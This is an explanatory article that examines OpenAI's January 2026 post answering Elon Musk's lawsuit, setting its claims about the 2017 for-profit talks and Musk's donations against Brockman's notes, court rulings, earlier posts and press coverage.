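# OpenAI's January 2026 post "The truth Elon left out": its claims, the records behind them and what the court decided

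## Who was suing whom in January 2026, and over what?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published "The truth Elon left out" on its website on 16 January 2026. At the time, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused them of taking money he had given to a charity and using it to build a business. Microsoft, which had put billions into that business, was also a defendant, and OpenAI was countersuing Musk. Musk's lawyers had filed a brief that quoted Brockman's private notes from 2017. In the post, OpenAI printed longer passages from the same notes and accused Musk of cherry-picking.

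### The founders and their go-between

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, having concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers lists this among the undisputed facts in her ruling of 15 January 2026, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders declared that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain, and that it would seek to "open source" its work, which means releasing it for others to use. The incorporation papers qualified the open-source promise with the words "when applicable", according to a fuller quotation in the same judge's ruling ten months earlier, the U.S. District Court for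 the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

Musk and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. Altman later became chief executive and has held the job since, except for a few days in 2023 between his firing and his return (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

Shivon Zilis, who appears constantly in the records, worked for Musk and carried messages between him and OpenAI. She is also the mother of four of his children. Gonzalez Rogers, describing an email of September 2017, calls her "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee", but Zilis was not yet on the board. According to Musk's own complaint, she served from March 2019 to March 2023, and OpenAI also says she joined after Musk left. So anyone who wrote to Zilis in 2017 was in effect writing to Musk's side.

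### What Musk gave

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. According to the judge, he paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Without the rent, the total is roughly $25 million, or five quarterly payments. That fits the trial coverage in Courthouse News, which reported that the quarterly payments lasted about a year.

Musk stopped the quarterly payments in 2017 but kept paying the rent. Just under $10 million of the total came after he had left the board, and he made the last payment on 14 September 2020, a year and a half after OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm. Musk's lawyers cited these late payments as evidence that he still believed what Altman and Brockman had told him. OpenAI's lawyers argued that a 2024 claim to recover the value of the money came too late because the last gift was in 2020.

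Musk's cash donations went to OpenAI through intermediaries, at first YC.org, which sponsored OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Once a donor pays into such a fund and takes the tax deduction, the fund owns the money and the donor can only advise where it should go. OpenAI's first argument in its October 2025 motion relied on this arrangement (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that Musk could not sue over the cash donations because, legally, he had not made them, but the judge was not persuaded.

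The largest of the other totals in circulation is a pledge. At its launch, OpenAI announced that Musk had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The number was Musk's idea. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and in a March 2024 post OpenAI quoted an email in which Musk asked for a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless".

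In March 2023 Musk tweeted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later he told CNBC that the sum was "on the order of $50 million". The Tribune reported that remark alongside an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, which could trace only $15 million. The use of intermediaries may partly explain why TechCrunch could not trace more, since a grant from a donor-advised fund need not name the donor.

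The figures for Musk's donations drew closer together once lawyers were involved. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI said Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer had told the court about $45 million, and in March 2025 the judge wrote of an undisputed "$44+ million". By January 2026 she was using $38 million, without explaining the change. Musk accepted $38 million on the witness stand in April 2026, "in strict monetary terms". He also wanted credit for his reputation and other intangibles, which in his view brought the total above $100 million, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). For the cash alone, $38 million is the safest figure because both sides used it at trial.

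### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it must spend any surplus on its purpose, and it has no shares to sell to investors. A C-corp is the ordinary American for-profit corporation, owned by its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) also has shareholders and can pay them profits, but its charter commits it to a public purpose as well. In 2017 the founders loosely called this a "B-corp". They were drawn to both kinds of company because either could raise capital from investors, and they had come to think AGI would cost far more than donors would give.

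OpenAI began as a nonprofit. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that capped the returns of investors and employees. OpenAI's witness put the cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had reached it. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new entity. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, another $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, the last in a successor entity called OpenAI Global, LLC.

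In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit side as a PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in its January 2026 post. OpenAI says the foundation controls the PBC. Musk objects to the balance between the two. He told the jury that he had not opposed a for-profit arm that served the nonprofit, but that "the for-profit has become the main thing".

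### The claims

Musk had four claims left against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in the part of the case that was ready for trial. The central one was breach of charitable trust. A donor who gives a charity money for a specific purpose, such as medical research, may create a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use the money for that purpose. Money given for the charity's general purposes is an ordinary gift. Musk says he donated on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source, while OpenAI says he made an ordinary gift.

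Gonzalez Rogers wrote in March 2025 that, apart from a handful of emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". This is why the two sides argue so hard over old messages and private notes.

Brockman's notes were especially valuable to Musk because he was claiming fraud. California law treats a promise as a false statement of fact if the person making it does not intend to keep it, so a private record of what Brockman wanted, written while he and Altman were reassuring Musk about the nonprofit, is nearly the best evidence a claimant could have. The constructive fraud claim covered the same conduct but depended on a special duty of trust that OpenAI owed Musk as a donor. Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that OpenAI had kept the benefit of his money after breaking an implied agreement about its use. He alleged that Microsoft had knowingly helped the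 others breach their duties.

All of these claims were subject to a statute of limitations, a deadline for suing. For fraud, it was three years from when Musk discovered the facts or should have. He sued in August 2024, so the fraud claim was too late if he discovered them, or should have, before August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the period was two years. Musk said he learned the truth only in 2023, but the jury decided the case against him on this question in May 2026. Bloomberg reported during the trial that he wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the October 2025 conversion.

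### Two lawsuits, four complaints

Musk first sued in February 2024, in a California state court, over what he called OpenAI's founding agreement. He withdrew that suit, as Fox Business' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk lawsuit, says he suggested for-profit entity* reports, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. On 14 November he amended the complaint, which now contained twenty-six claims, and added Zilis and his own AI company, xAI, as plaintiffs. The new defendants included Microsoft and Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who also sat on Microsoft's board.

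Musk asked for a preliminary injunction on 29 November 2024 (OpenAI, 2026), which would have blocked OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. Gonzalez Rogers refused it on 4 March 2025. This was a win for OpenAI, but a narrow one on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She thought that question was a "toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction. But she also wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered an early trial on that claim.

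In April 2025 the judge divided the case into two phases. That month OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of unfair competition and interference with its business. Those went into the later phase, along with the antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk filed his second amended complaint on 22 May 2025, with xAI still a plaintiff but Zilis no longer one. In October the judge made him choose between two claims, and he dropped breach of an implied contract and kept unjust enrichment.

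OpenAI's post calls the "latest variant of this lawsuit" Musk's "fourth attempt at these particular claims". That is correct as a count of complaints: one in state court, then the original federal complaint and its two amended versions. But on 13 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) had already described Musk's newest filing as his "fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims". Only three complaints existed at that date, so the fourth attempt was presumably the request for an injunction two weeks earlier. By that count, the May 2025 complaint was at least the fifth attempt.

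OpenAI's phrase "these particular claims" is harder to defend. Musk brought two lawsuits, not four, and withdrew the first. Amending a complaint is a routine step within a single case. The legal claims also changed considerably. OpenAI's own lawyers pointed this out in October 2024, complaining that Musk had "larded" the old founding agreement "with allegations of fraud, racketeering, and false advertising" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). By January 2026 the racketeering and contract claims were gone and the charitable trust claim had become central. Musk's underlying grievance stayed the same, so the description is fair if OpenAI meant only that.

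### The hearing and the unsealed evidence

On 17 October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court can give only when no important fact is in real dispute. Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on 7 January 2026. Musk's lawyers conceded that one claim against Microsoft had failed because the contract claim had been abandoned, and that another relied on the same evidence as the claim that Microsoft had helped a breach. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had never expected any compensation for his contributions, an argument they had seemed to drop in their written reply. On 15 January the judge sent all four claims against OpenAI and its leaders to a jury, along with the one remaining claim against Microsoft.

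By then, much of the evidence was public. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), a newsletter article of 16 January, picked out highlights from thousands of unsealed pages. The judge had granted the parties' joint request to keep some material sealed, but promised to review the sealing of anything they used at trial. OpenAI published its post on the same day as Heath's article. The most damaging lines from Brockman's notes were already public in the judge's order.

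## What does the post say, and how does it argue?

OpenAI built the post around three comparisons, with a summary of its case before them and a narrative of 2018 and after following them. Each comparison starts with a passage from Musk's filing, continues with a longer extract from the notes that Musk's lawyers had quoted, and ends with OpenAI's commentary. The first extract comes from the September call notes and the other two from the November notes. OpenAI introduces all three as "the actual" notes. Blue marks the words that appear in Musk's filing, and red marks words that OpenAI emphasises. Purple, used only in the third extract, marks Brockman's record of what Musk said. The initials "gdb" stand for Brockman.

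In the summary, OpenAI says that its founders, including Musk, agreed in 2017 on a for-profit structure as the next phase. It says the talks ended when the others refused to give Musk full control. They also turned down a merger with Tesla, and Musk then quit, encouraging them to raise billions of dollars on their own. "No one ever lied to Elon," OpenAI writes. According to OpenAI, the worst lines in Brockman's notes show that he and Sutskever thought it would be dishonest to accept Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit and then convert anyway, so they never accepted them.

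The post accuses the lawyers of cherry-picking, and it prints the two texts together, which lets readers see how much of a note the lawyers used. In the second comparison, the lawyers took one clause from Brockman's note about a breakfast with Sutskever and left out the long discussion with Altman recorded above it.

The first comparison works less well. Musk's lawyers had quoted two phrases to show what he insisted on, one about a new entity serving the nonprofit's mission and one about OpenAI staying "essentially" philanthropic. Only the second phrase is in OpenAI's extract, so readers cannot judge whether the lawyers quoted the first one fairly. The lawyers also acknowledged in the same passage that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm, so when OpenAI replies that Musk did not think it had to remain solely a nonprofit, it is partly making a point the passage does not deny.

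### The earlier posts

OpenAI had told most of this story twice before. OpenAI (2024) published "OpenAI and Elon Musk" on 5 March 2024, the week after Musk first sued. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba signed it. They used "the billionaire's own emails" against him, as Metz and Ghaffary put it in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (2024). The post outlined the agreement on a for-profit, Musk's demand for majority equity, the Tesla proposal and his departure. The signatories also called Musk "someone whom we've deeply admired".

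The second post, "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", appeared on 13 December 2024, two weeks after Musk asked for an injunction. OpenAI arranged it as a timeline, with emails, text messages and a company registration. In the earliest email, from November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, Musk suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". The technology site Engadget, in *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails*, saw the post as a second attempt to achieve the effect of the first.

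OpenAI changed the date of the agreement on a for-profit from "late 2017" in its March post to the summer of 2017 in its December post. Only the summer date fits the emails, since Musk declared the discussions over on 20 September.

Both posts relied mainly on Musk's own writing. The January 2026 post added long extracts from Brockman's notes, so for the first time in the series OpenAI had to explain its own president's private words. The tone had also hardened. In December 2024 OpenAI said it had "great respect for Elon's accomplishments", and thirteen months later it accused him of a "campaign of harassment".

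The January 2026 post contains nothing about open source, although Musk said openness was one of his two conditions for donating. OpenAI had addressed the subject in its first post, in March 2024. It said Musk had understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing AGI, and cited his one-word reply, "Yup", to an email in which Sutskever proposed becoming less open over time.

The series continued with another OpenAI page, "The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI", which PC Gamer reported on during the trial. OpenAI has since added the jury's verdict to it. The page attributes Musk's behaviour to jealousy and "regret for walking away from OpenAI".

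### The claims and their support

In the January 2026 post, OpenAI makes about two dozen factual claims about Musk and the other founders. It shows or quotes a document for fewer than half of them. The last column shows in which of the three posts OpenAI first made each claim.

| OpenAI's claim | Support in the January 2026 post | Earliest post |
|---|---|---|
| Musk was willing to move OpenAI to a for-profit form | September call notes | March 2024 |
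| Musk said only that the nonprofit should survive "in some form" | September call notes | January 2026 |
| Sutskever, not Musk, suggested tying the for-profit to the mission | September call notes | January 2026 |
| Brockman and Sutskever preferred a B-corp but were open to staying a nonprofit | November notes | January 2026 |
| The others considered removing Musk from the board | November notes | January 2026 |
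| Musk thought OpenAI could not raise $10 billion | November notes | March 2024, without the figure |
| Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla | November notes, which show the others discussing Tesla but not his offer | March 2024 |
| Sutskever thought it morally wrong to remove Musk | One quoted line | January 2026 |
| Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" | One quoted line | December 2024, with the email |
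| OpenAI told Musk about a new fundraising structure before he quit | One quoted line | December 2024, with the email |
| Musk created a PBC for OpenAI | None | December 2024, with the registration |
| Musk demanded majority equity and full control | None | March 2024 |
| Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars | None | December 2024 |
| Musk spoke of his children controlling AGI | None | January 2026 |
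| Musk asked the others to check his references | None | January 2026 |
| OpenAI staff worked on Tesla's Autopilot at Musk's request | None | January 2026 |
| In October 2017 Musk asked for two more board seats, a promise not to quit and a promise not to poach staff | None | January 2026 |
| Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to those terms | None | January 2026 |
| Musk and his key staff knew that the two preferred a B-corp | None | January 2026 |
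| Zilis said a B-corp with Musk might be possible after six to nine months | None | January 2026 |
| Musk later called the failure of the for-profit plan a happy accident | None | January 2026 |
| Musk briefly backed an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, to raise $10 billion | None | January 2026 |
| Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance unless it raised billions | None | March 2024 |
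| Musk supported OpenAI's search for billions as he left | None | March 2024 |
| Zilis helped OpenAI's leaders handle Musk's moods | None | January 2026 |

Even the documented claims depend on Brockman's notes. The purple passages are his version of Musk's words, not a transcript. Brockman was a defendant by 2026, but he is very unlikely to have had a jury in mind when he wrote the notes in 2017.

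The most personal claims have no supporting document. They appear in OpenAI's commentary on the September call, just after its discussion of the extract, so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for part of the record. OpenAI says that Musk wanted full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past", and that he surprised the others by bringing up his children in a discussion of succession. It also says that Musk invited them to check references with people who had worked closely with him. One of these people, whom OpenAI does not name, compared OpenAI to Musk's Mars plans, which had begun as philanthropy and become a business, and said that Musk tends to vilify people who leave his companies.

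The post is more specific about Autopilot. OpenAI says Musk asked it in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving program. Brockman, Sutskever and the researchers Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent significant time on this, and Musk then hired Karpathy for Tesla. OpenAI concludes that Musk "never truly treated OpenAI as an independent non-profit". The episode may damage Musk's credibility as a guardian of the charity, but it has little to do with whether Brockman misled him in November.

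A claim that this post doesn't document may be documented elsewhere. The December 2024 post includes the registration of the PBC, dated 15 September 2017, and a text message in which Zilis described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent. In October 2022, Altman asked Zilis how to answer a message from Musk, and she advised him, "don't text back immediately", which fits the description of her as a guide to Musk's moods. None of the three posts contains a document for the remark about the children, the reference checks or the work on Autopilot.

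The earlier posts also complicate two of the claims. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that Musk "didn't care about equity personally" but needed $80 billion for Mars. In January 2026 it kept the Mars claim, dropped the statement about equity and added that Musk said he "needed and deserved majority equity". The two versions are compatible, but the second makes him sound greedier.

The other claim is the "0% chance", which OpenAI's summary links to Musk's departure in February 2018. That figure comes from an email Musk sent on 26 December 2018, ten months after he left. He gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google and its AI lab DeepMind "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI had some basis for the earlier date, because Musk had written in early February 2018 that Tesla was the only path with any hope of rivalling Google, and that even Tesla's chance was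 small but not zero.

### Why 16 January?

OpenAI presented the post as a reply to Musk's "latest court filing", but the filing was not new. It appears to be his opposition to the summary judgment motion that OpenAI (2025) filed in October. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that motion the day before the post, and wrote in her order that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" (reproduced on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

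OpenAI does not mention the ruling in the post and did not explain the post's timing. The most likely reason is that the judge had just included Brockman's most damaging lines in a public order, and OpenAI wanted readers to see them in a more favorable context. Reporters were already going through the evidence, which had become public only the week before, as Heath noted. Musk's lawyers filed their request for $79 billion to $134 billion in damages on the day of the post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026).

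The post is a defendant's advocacy, published a little over three months before the trial was due to start on 27 April. OpenAI selected the extracts, decided which words to emphasise and wrote the explanations, and nobody swore to any of it or faced cross-examination. Its only named author is OpenAI, although the commentary describes what Brockman and Sutskever felt in November 2017 and why they acted as they did. Brockman's intentions were central to the fraud claim, so the post's account of them outlines the defence that OpenAI's witnesses would have to support at trial.

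### The reactions of Altman, Musk and the press

Altman promoted the post on X the same day. He wrote that Musk was "cherry-picking things to make greg look bad", that Musk had been pushing for a new structure, and that Brockman and Sutskever had spent a lot of time trying to meet his demands. In a second message, which NDTV (2026) also quoted, Altman copied out the passage about Mars, control and the children and introduced it as "a part I had forgotten". OpenAI had published the Mars figure in December 2024, but not the part about the children.

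Musk does not seem to have answered the post directly. He wrote on X that day, "Can't wait to start the trial", and promised that the evidence would "blow your mind", but NDTV noted that he was replying to someone else's message, which put his chance of winning at 57 percent. His lawyer Marc Toberoff commented on the ruling rather than the post. In an email quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), he said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given Musk "knowingly false assurances", and he adapted a line from *Macbeth* about false faces and false hearts.

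Several technology and business outlets largely relayed OpenAI's account, including its undocumented claims. The Decoder put the remark about the children in its headline, *Elon Musk proposed his children should inherit control of human-like AI* (2026), but carefully attributed it to OpenAI. Other outlets were less careful about sourcing. Windows Central's *OpenAI rejected a Tesla merger years ago* said Musk "revealed" that he was reluctant to invest without full control, although the information came from OpenAI. The financial news service Benzinga reported that OpenAI was "citing internal notes" about Musk's demands for control and his succession plans (Gairola, 2026). The post contains no such notes, only OpenAI's description of the conversations.

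The post also brought the damaging lines to a wider audience. Windows Central quoted two of them at length, including the one where Brockman calls a conversion without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt".

Coverage that focused on the evidence was worse for OpenAI. On 18 January ChatGPT Is Eating the World acknowledged that some readings of the notes were "perhaps innocuous", but stressed that another would support Musk's fraud claim. It also described the notes as under seal, two days after OpenAI had published long extracts from them. Swift (2026) wrote in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, a 20 January article for the legal news service MLex, that the notes were likely to be "a major problem" for the defendants. OpenAI's longer extracts had not changed that view by the time the trial was due to open. On 27 April Fortune (2026) still called the notes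 the "most damaging single piece of evidence" that Musk had been lied to when he donated.

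## Did Musk agree in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company?

Musk agreed for a short time in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. In July he doubted that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit, and by September he was asking how to turn it into something else and had a company registered for the purpose. OpenAI's post says that it and Musk agreed on a for-profit structure as the next phase, and the documents support that claim in principle. But the founders never settled the terms, and Musk's agreement in September 2017 did not extend to the company that OpenAI built in 2019.

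### Why donations looked too small

Both sides accept that the founders needed more money. Musk's lawyers wrote in their filing that the founders had come to worry that AGI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise in donations. OpenAI made the same point in its October 2025 motion, and the judge included it in her account of the facts.

The concern came from the cost of computing. In June 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game for two teams of five. On 12 June Sutskever sent Musk an update, which OpenAI published in December 2024, explaining why this kind of work was about to become much more expensive. Until recently, a lab with a large cluster of computers could run many experiments at once but could not run a single large experiment any faster. This limited Google's advantage, since Sutskever thought 95 percent of progress came from running big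 experiments quickly. Researchers had now found ways to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, so the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete, he wrote, was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

Each experiment on a simplified version of Dota, with one player on each side, already used more than 1,000 processor cores. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs, the chips labs use to train AI, within one or two months. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

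A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email headed "The business of building AGI". He argued that AI breakthroughs had always come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and build bigger models when experiments run faster. So he thought the speed of a lab's hardware limited what it could discover. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000.

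He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. The equipment would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, although he believed AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and to secure exclusive access to new chips, possibly from the startup Cerebras.

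Donors could have covered the first year. The new GPUs would have cost a little less than the $20 million a year that Musk was giving, though OpenAI also had salaries to pay. But OpenAI received about $133 million in contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020, according to its October 2025 motion, or roughly one seventy-fifth of the $10 billion.

If anything, Sutskever's estimate was too low. Microsoft alone had agreed to invest $13 billion by January 2023, and OpenAI was still raising money after that. The estimate was a guess, though, and he made it while trying to persuade a major donor to help find more money. He was also an optimist, predicting in the same email that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

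The need for capital did not by itself settle what form OpenAI should take. Sutskever's email mentions only "options to obtain the relevant funding", not a for-profit company. The practical argument for a for-profit company was that investors, who expect a return, will put in far more money than donors. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had met while fundraising had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

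### Musk's messages before September

OpenAI traces Musk's interest in a for-profit back to November 2015, when he suggested a C-corp with a parallel nonprofit. His reason was incentives, not raising capital. Altman had proposed a nonprofit tied to Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, and Musk thought that paying people in Y Combinator stock as well as a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". OpenAI printed the whole email in December 2024, but it replaced the sentence about incentives with an ellipsis in the quotation that introduces the email. It then said its structure later had to change to attract capital, which makes Musk's email look like an early version of the same argument.

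Musk had also already accepted a nonprofit. In June 2015 he answered "Agree on all" to a plan from Altman that included one, according to the March 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and in December he helped launch it. At trial, Musk said that he could have made OpenAI a for-profit from the start but "chose not to", Quartz (2026) reported. The November email is consistent with that, but it does show that he did not object in principle to a for-profit.

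The messages from the summer of 2017 matter more. On 13 July, the day after Sutskever's long email, Brockman met Musk and that night texted Zilis an account of the meeting. They had discussed a merger with Cerebras, which led them to discuss OpenAI's structure. Musk had said that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. This is Brockman's summary, but he wrote it within hours, to someone who worked for Musk and could easily have checked it. Brockman also reported that Musk, despite his doubts about the nonprofit, was on his way to Sun Valley to ask someone for a donation to it.

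On 21 July Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work, and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project from some unknown date. Musk neither accepted nor rejected this. He said he had a "tentative game plan" of his own and suggested talking at the weekend.

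Savitt showed the jury an email, apparently the one OpenAI published, in which Musk wrote of a need to "change course". Bloomberg reported that Musk wanted to keep up with business demands, but the worry he states in the published email is China.

On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. That night Musk wrote to the other founders that it was "[t]ime to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event". He did not say what the next step was. He probably meant a for-profit company, since the message followed a month of talk about OpenAI's structure, but it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's timeline suggests.

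OpenAI's timeline next covers the negotiations over terms, omitting another August email that Musk's lawyers gave to the court. After Zilis described the corporate structure that Altman and Brockman were proposing, Musk called it "very annoying", asked her to encourage them to go and start a company, and said he had had enough. Musk's side used the email to argue that his donations depended on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. It could equally mean that he disliked this particular proposal, since within weeks he was himself discussing a new company with Brockman and Sutskever.

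### The September call

OpenAI does not give the exact date of the call, but it says Musk created his company shortly afterwards, so the call took place before 15 September. Brockman began by asking how much of Musk's time they should plan for. Musk said it was his top priority. He said they had to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp, a C-corp "or something". He thought it was vital to explain the change well and keep the moral high ground.

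Sutskever mentioned keeping the nonprofit and adding a C-corp, but found this less appealing because a C-corp would not be "beholden" to anything. He preferred a new entity bound to OpenAI's mission, which he described as reducing existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk agreed that this sounded better. He said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up, but it seemed the right move. He added that he would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form". Sutskever had no opinion on keeping the nonprofit, as long as the "main entity" was fundamentally philanthropic.

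Musk then asked about a name. Sutskever wanted to keep "OpenAI" for continuity, and Musk agreed. Musk ended by promising to look into B-corps the next day and move as quickly as possible.

The notes are strong evidence for OpenAI because Musk himself raised the move away from a nonprofit, in his first substantial answer. His lawyers can hardly dismiss the notes as unreliable, since they quoted them too.

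### How Musk's lawyers and the judge described it

OpenAI is right to complain here that Musk's lawyers quoted him selectively. They told the court that he had insisted that OpenAI "remain" an essentially philanthropic endeavor. The words they quoted are accurate, but "remain" is their own word and replaces Musk's "transition from non-profit". The sentence could mean that OpenAI would change its legal form and keep its philanthropic character, which Musk did want. But in a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had to stay a nonprofit, most readers would think he had insisted on that, when he was asking how it could stop being one.

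Gonzalez Rogers used very similar wording in her January 2026 order, which FindLaw published. She wrote that Musk "insisted throughout those discussions" that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", and cited Exhibit 39. Neither the order nor the post identifies that exhibit, but it is probably the September call notes. The phrase is the same, and Exhibits 40 to 44 run roughly in date order from late September 2017 to January 2018, so a document from earlier in September would fit just before them.

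If Exhibit 39 is the call notes, the judge repeated the filing's problem and made it worse, because notes of one call cannot show what Musk insisted on "throughout" the discussions. She also wrote that the other three founders appeared to favor a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Later in the order, she relayed OpenAI's argument that the Tesla suggestion came in February 2018. Her account of 2017 does not mention the company Musk registered.

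This does not make her ruling wrong, because at that stage she had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk and was deciding only whether a jury should hear the case. But her sentence does not independently confirm that Musk wanted OpenAI to stay a nonprofit in September 2017.

Her earlier order, from March 2025, matched the documents more closely. In it she noted evidence suggesting that Musk himself had considered converting OpenAI to a for-profit, which was one reason she called the charitable trust question a toss-up. The document she cited was an exhibit to Musk's own complaint.

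### How OpenAI described it

OpenAI stretches the same notes in the other direction. Its post says that "Ilya, not Elon" suggested connecting the for-profit to OpenAI's mission. Sutskever was the first on the call to propose binding the new entity to a stated mission. But Musk had said before Sutskever spoke that the new entity should be essentially philanthropic, and he then endorsed Sutskever's version. Someone who read only OpenAI's commentary would think that Musk wanted an ordinary business and that the concern for the mission came from Sutskever.

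OpenAI also says that Musk asked "only" for the nonprofit to survive in some form. That accurately describes how vague he was, but OpenAI leaves out that Sutskever, whom it presents as the one concerned with the mission, had no opinion on whether the nonprofit should survive.

The larger exaggeration is OpenAI's claim that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Both the 2017 plan and today's structure include a nonprofit and a for-profit PBC. Today, though, the nonprofit is supposed to control the company and owns about a quarter of it. In the part of the call OpenAI printed, nobody proposed either arrangement. Sutskever's first idea, to keep a nonprofit alongside a company, was the closest to today's structure, but he and Musk preferred a new main entity that would take over the OpenAI name, with the nonprofit surviving in a role they did not define.

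Musk's next surviving proposal, in an email dated 13 September, gave the nonprofit no more power. He sketched a board for the new company with seats for investors, the other founders and independent directors, but reserved none for the nonprofit. This counts against OpenAI's "exact structure" claim, and also against Musk's testimony to the jury that any for-profit had to serve the nonprofit.

### The company Musk registered

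On 15 September 2017, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI says that Musk told him to do so and that the name followed the pattern of SpaceX's official name, Space Exploration Technologies. At trial, Musk acknowledged that he had directed a representative to file the paperwork for a B-corp, but said it "turned out not to be" needed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026).

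With the registration, Musk had gone beyond talking about a for-profit, but registering a company is cheap and commits nobody to using it. There is no sign that OpenAI moved any money, staff or technology into this one, and Musk ended the talks five days later. The registration also supports part of his account, because he chose a PBC over an ordinary C-corp after mentioning both on the call.

### What Musk says he would have accepted

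Musk does not deny discussing a for-profit company. His lawyers told the court that the founders had considered one, citing his deposition, the sworn testimony he gave before the trial. In it, Musk said he came to suspect in 2017 that Altman and Brockman really wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". He said he was willing to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would remain a nonprofit, open-source company.

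Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that he had not opposed a for-profit arm as long as the tail did not wag the dog, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). The arm he described would have a limit on its profits and would cease to exist once someone had "figured out" AGI. The next day he said that a for-profit could help the nonprofit but could not "far exceed" it. He called the 2017 talks mere "brainstorming".

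Musk testified on 30 April that he had known about the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). Savitt asked him to identify any messages in which he had objected to the changes proposed in 2018 or 2019. Musk repeated that he accepted a nonprofit with a capped for-profit arm, and Savitt said that was not the question. Savitt then tried several times to ask whether Musk had been open to a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, but withdrew the question, according to a running log of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

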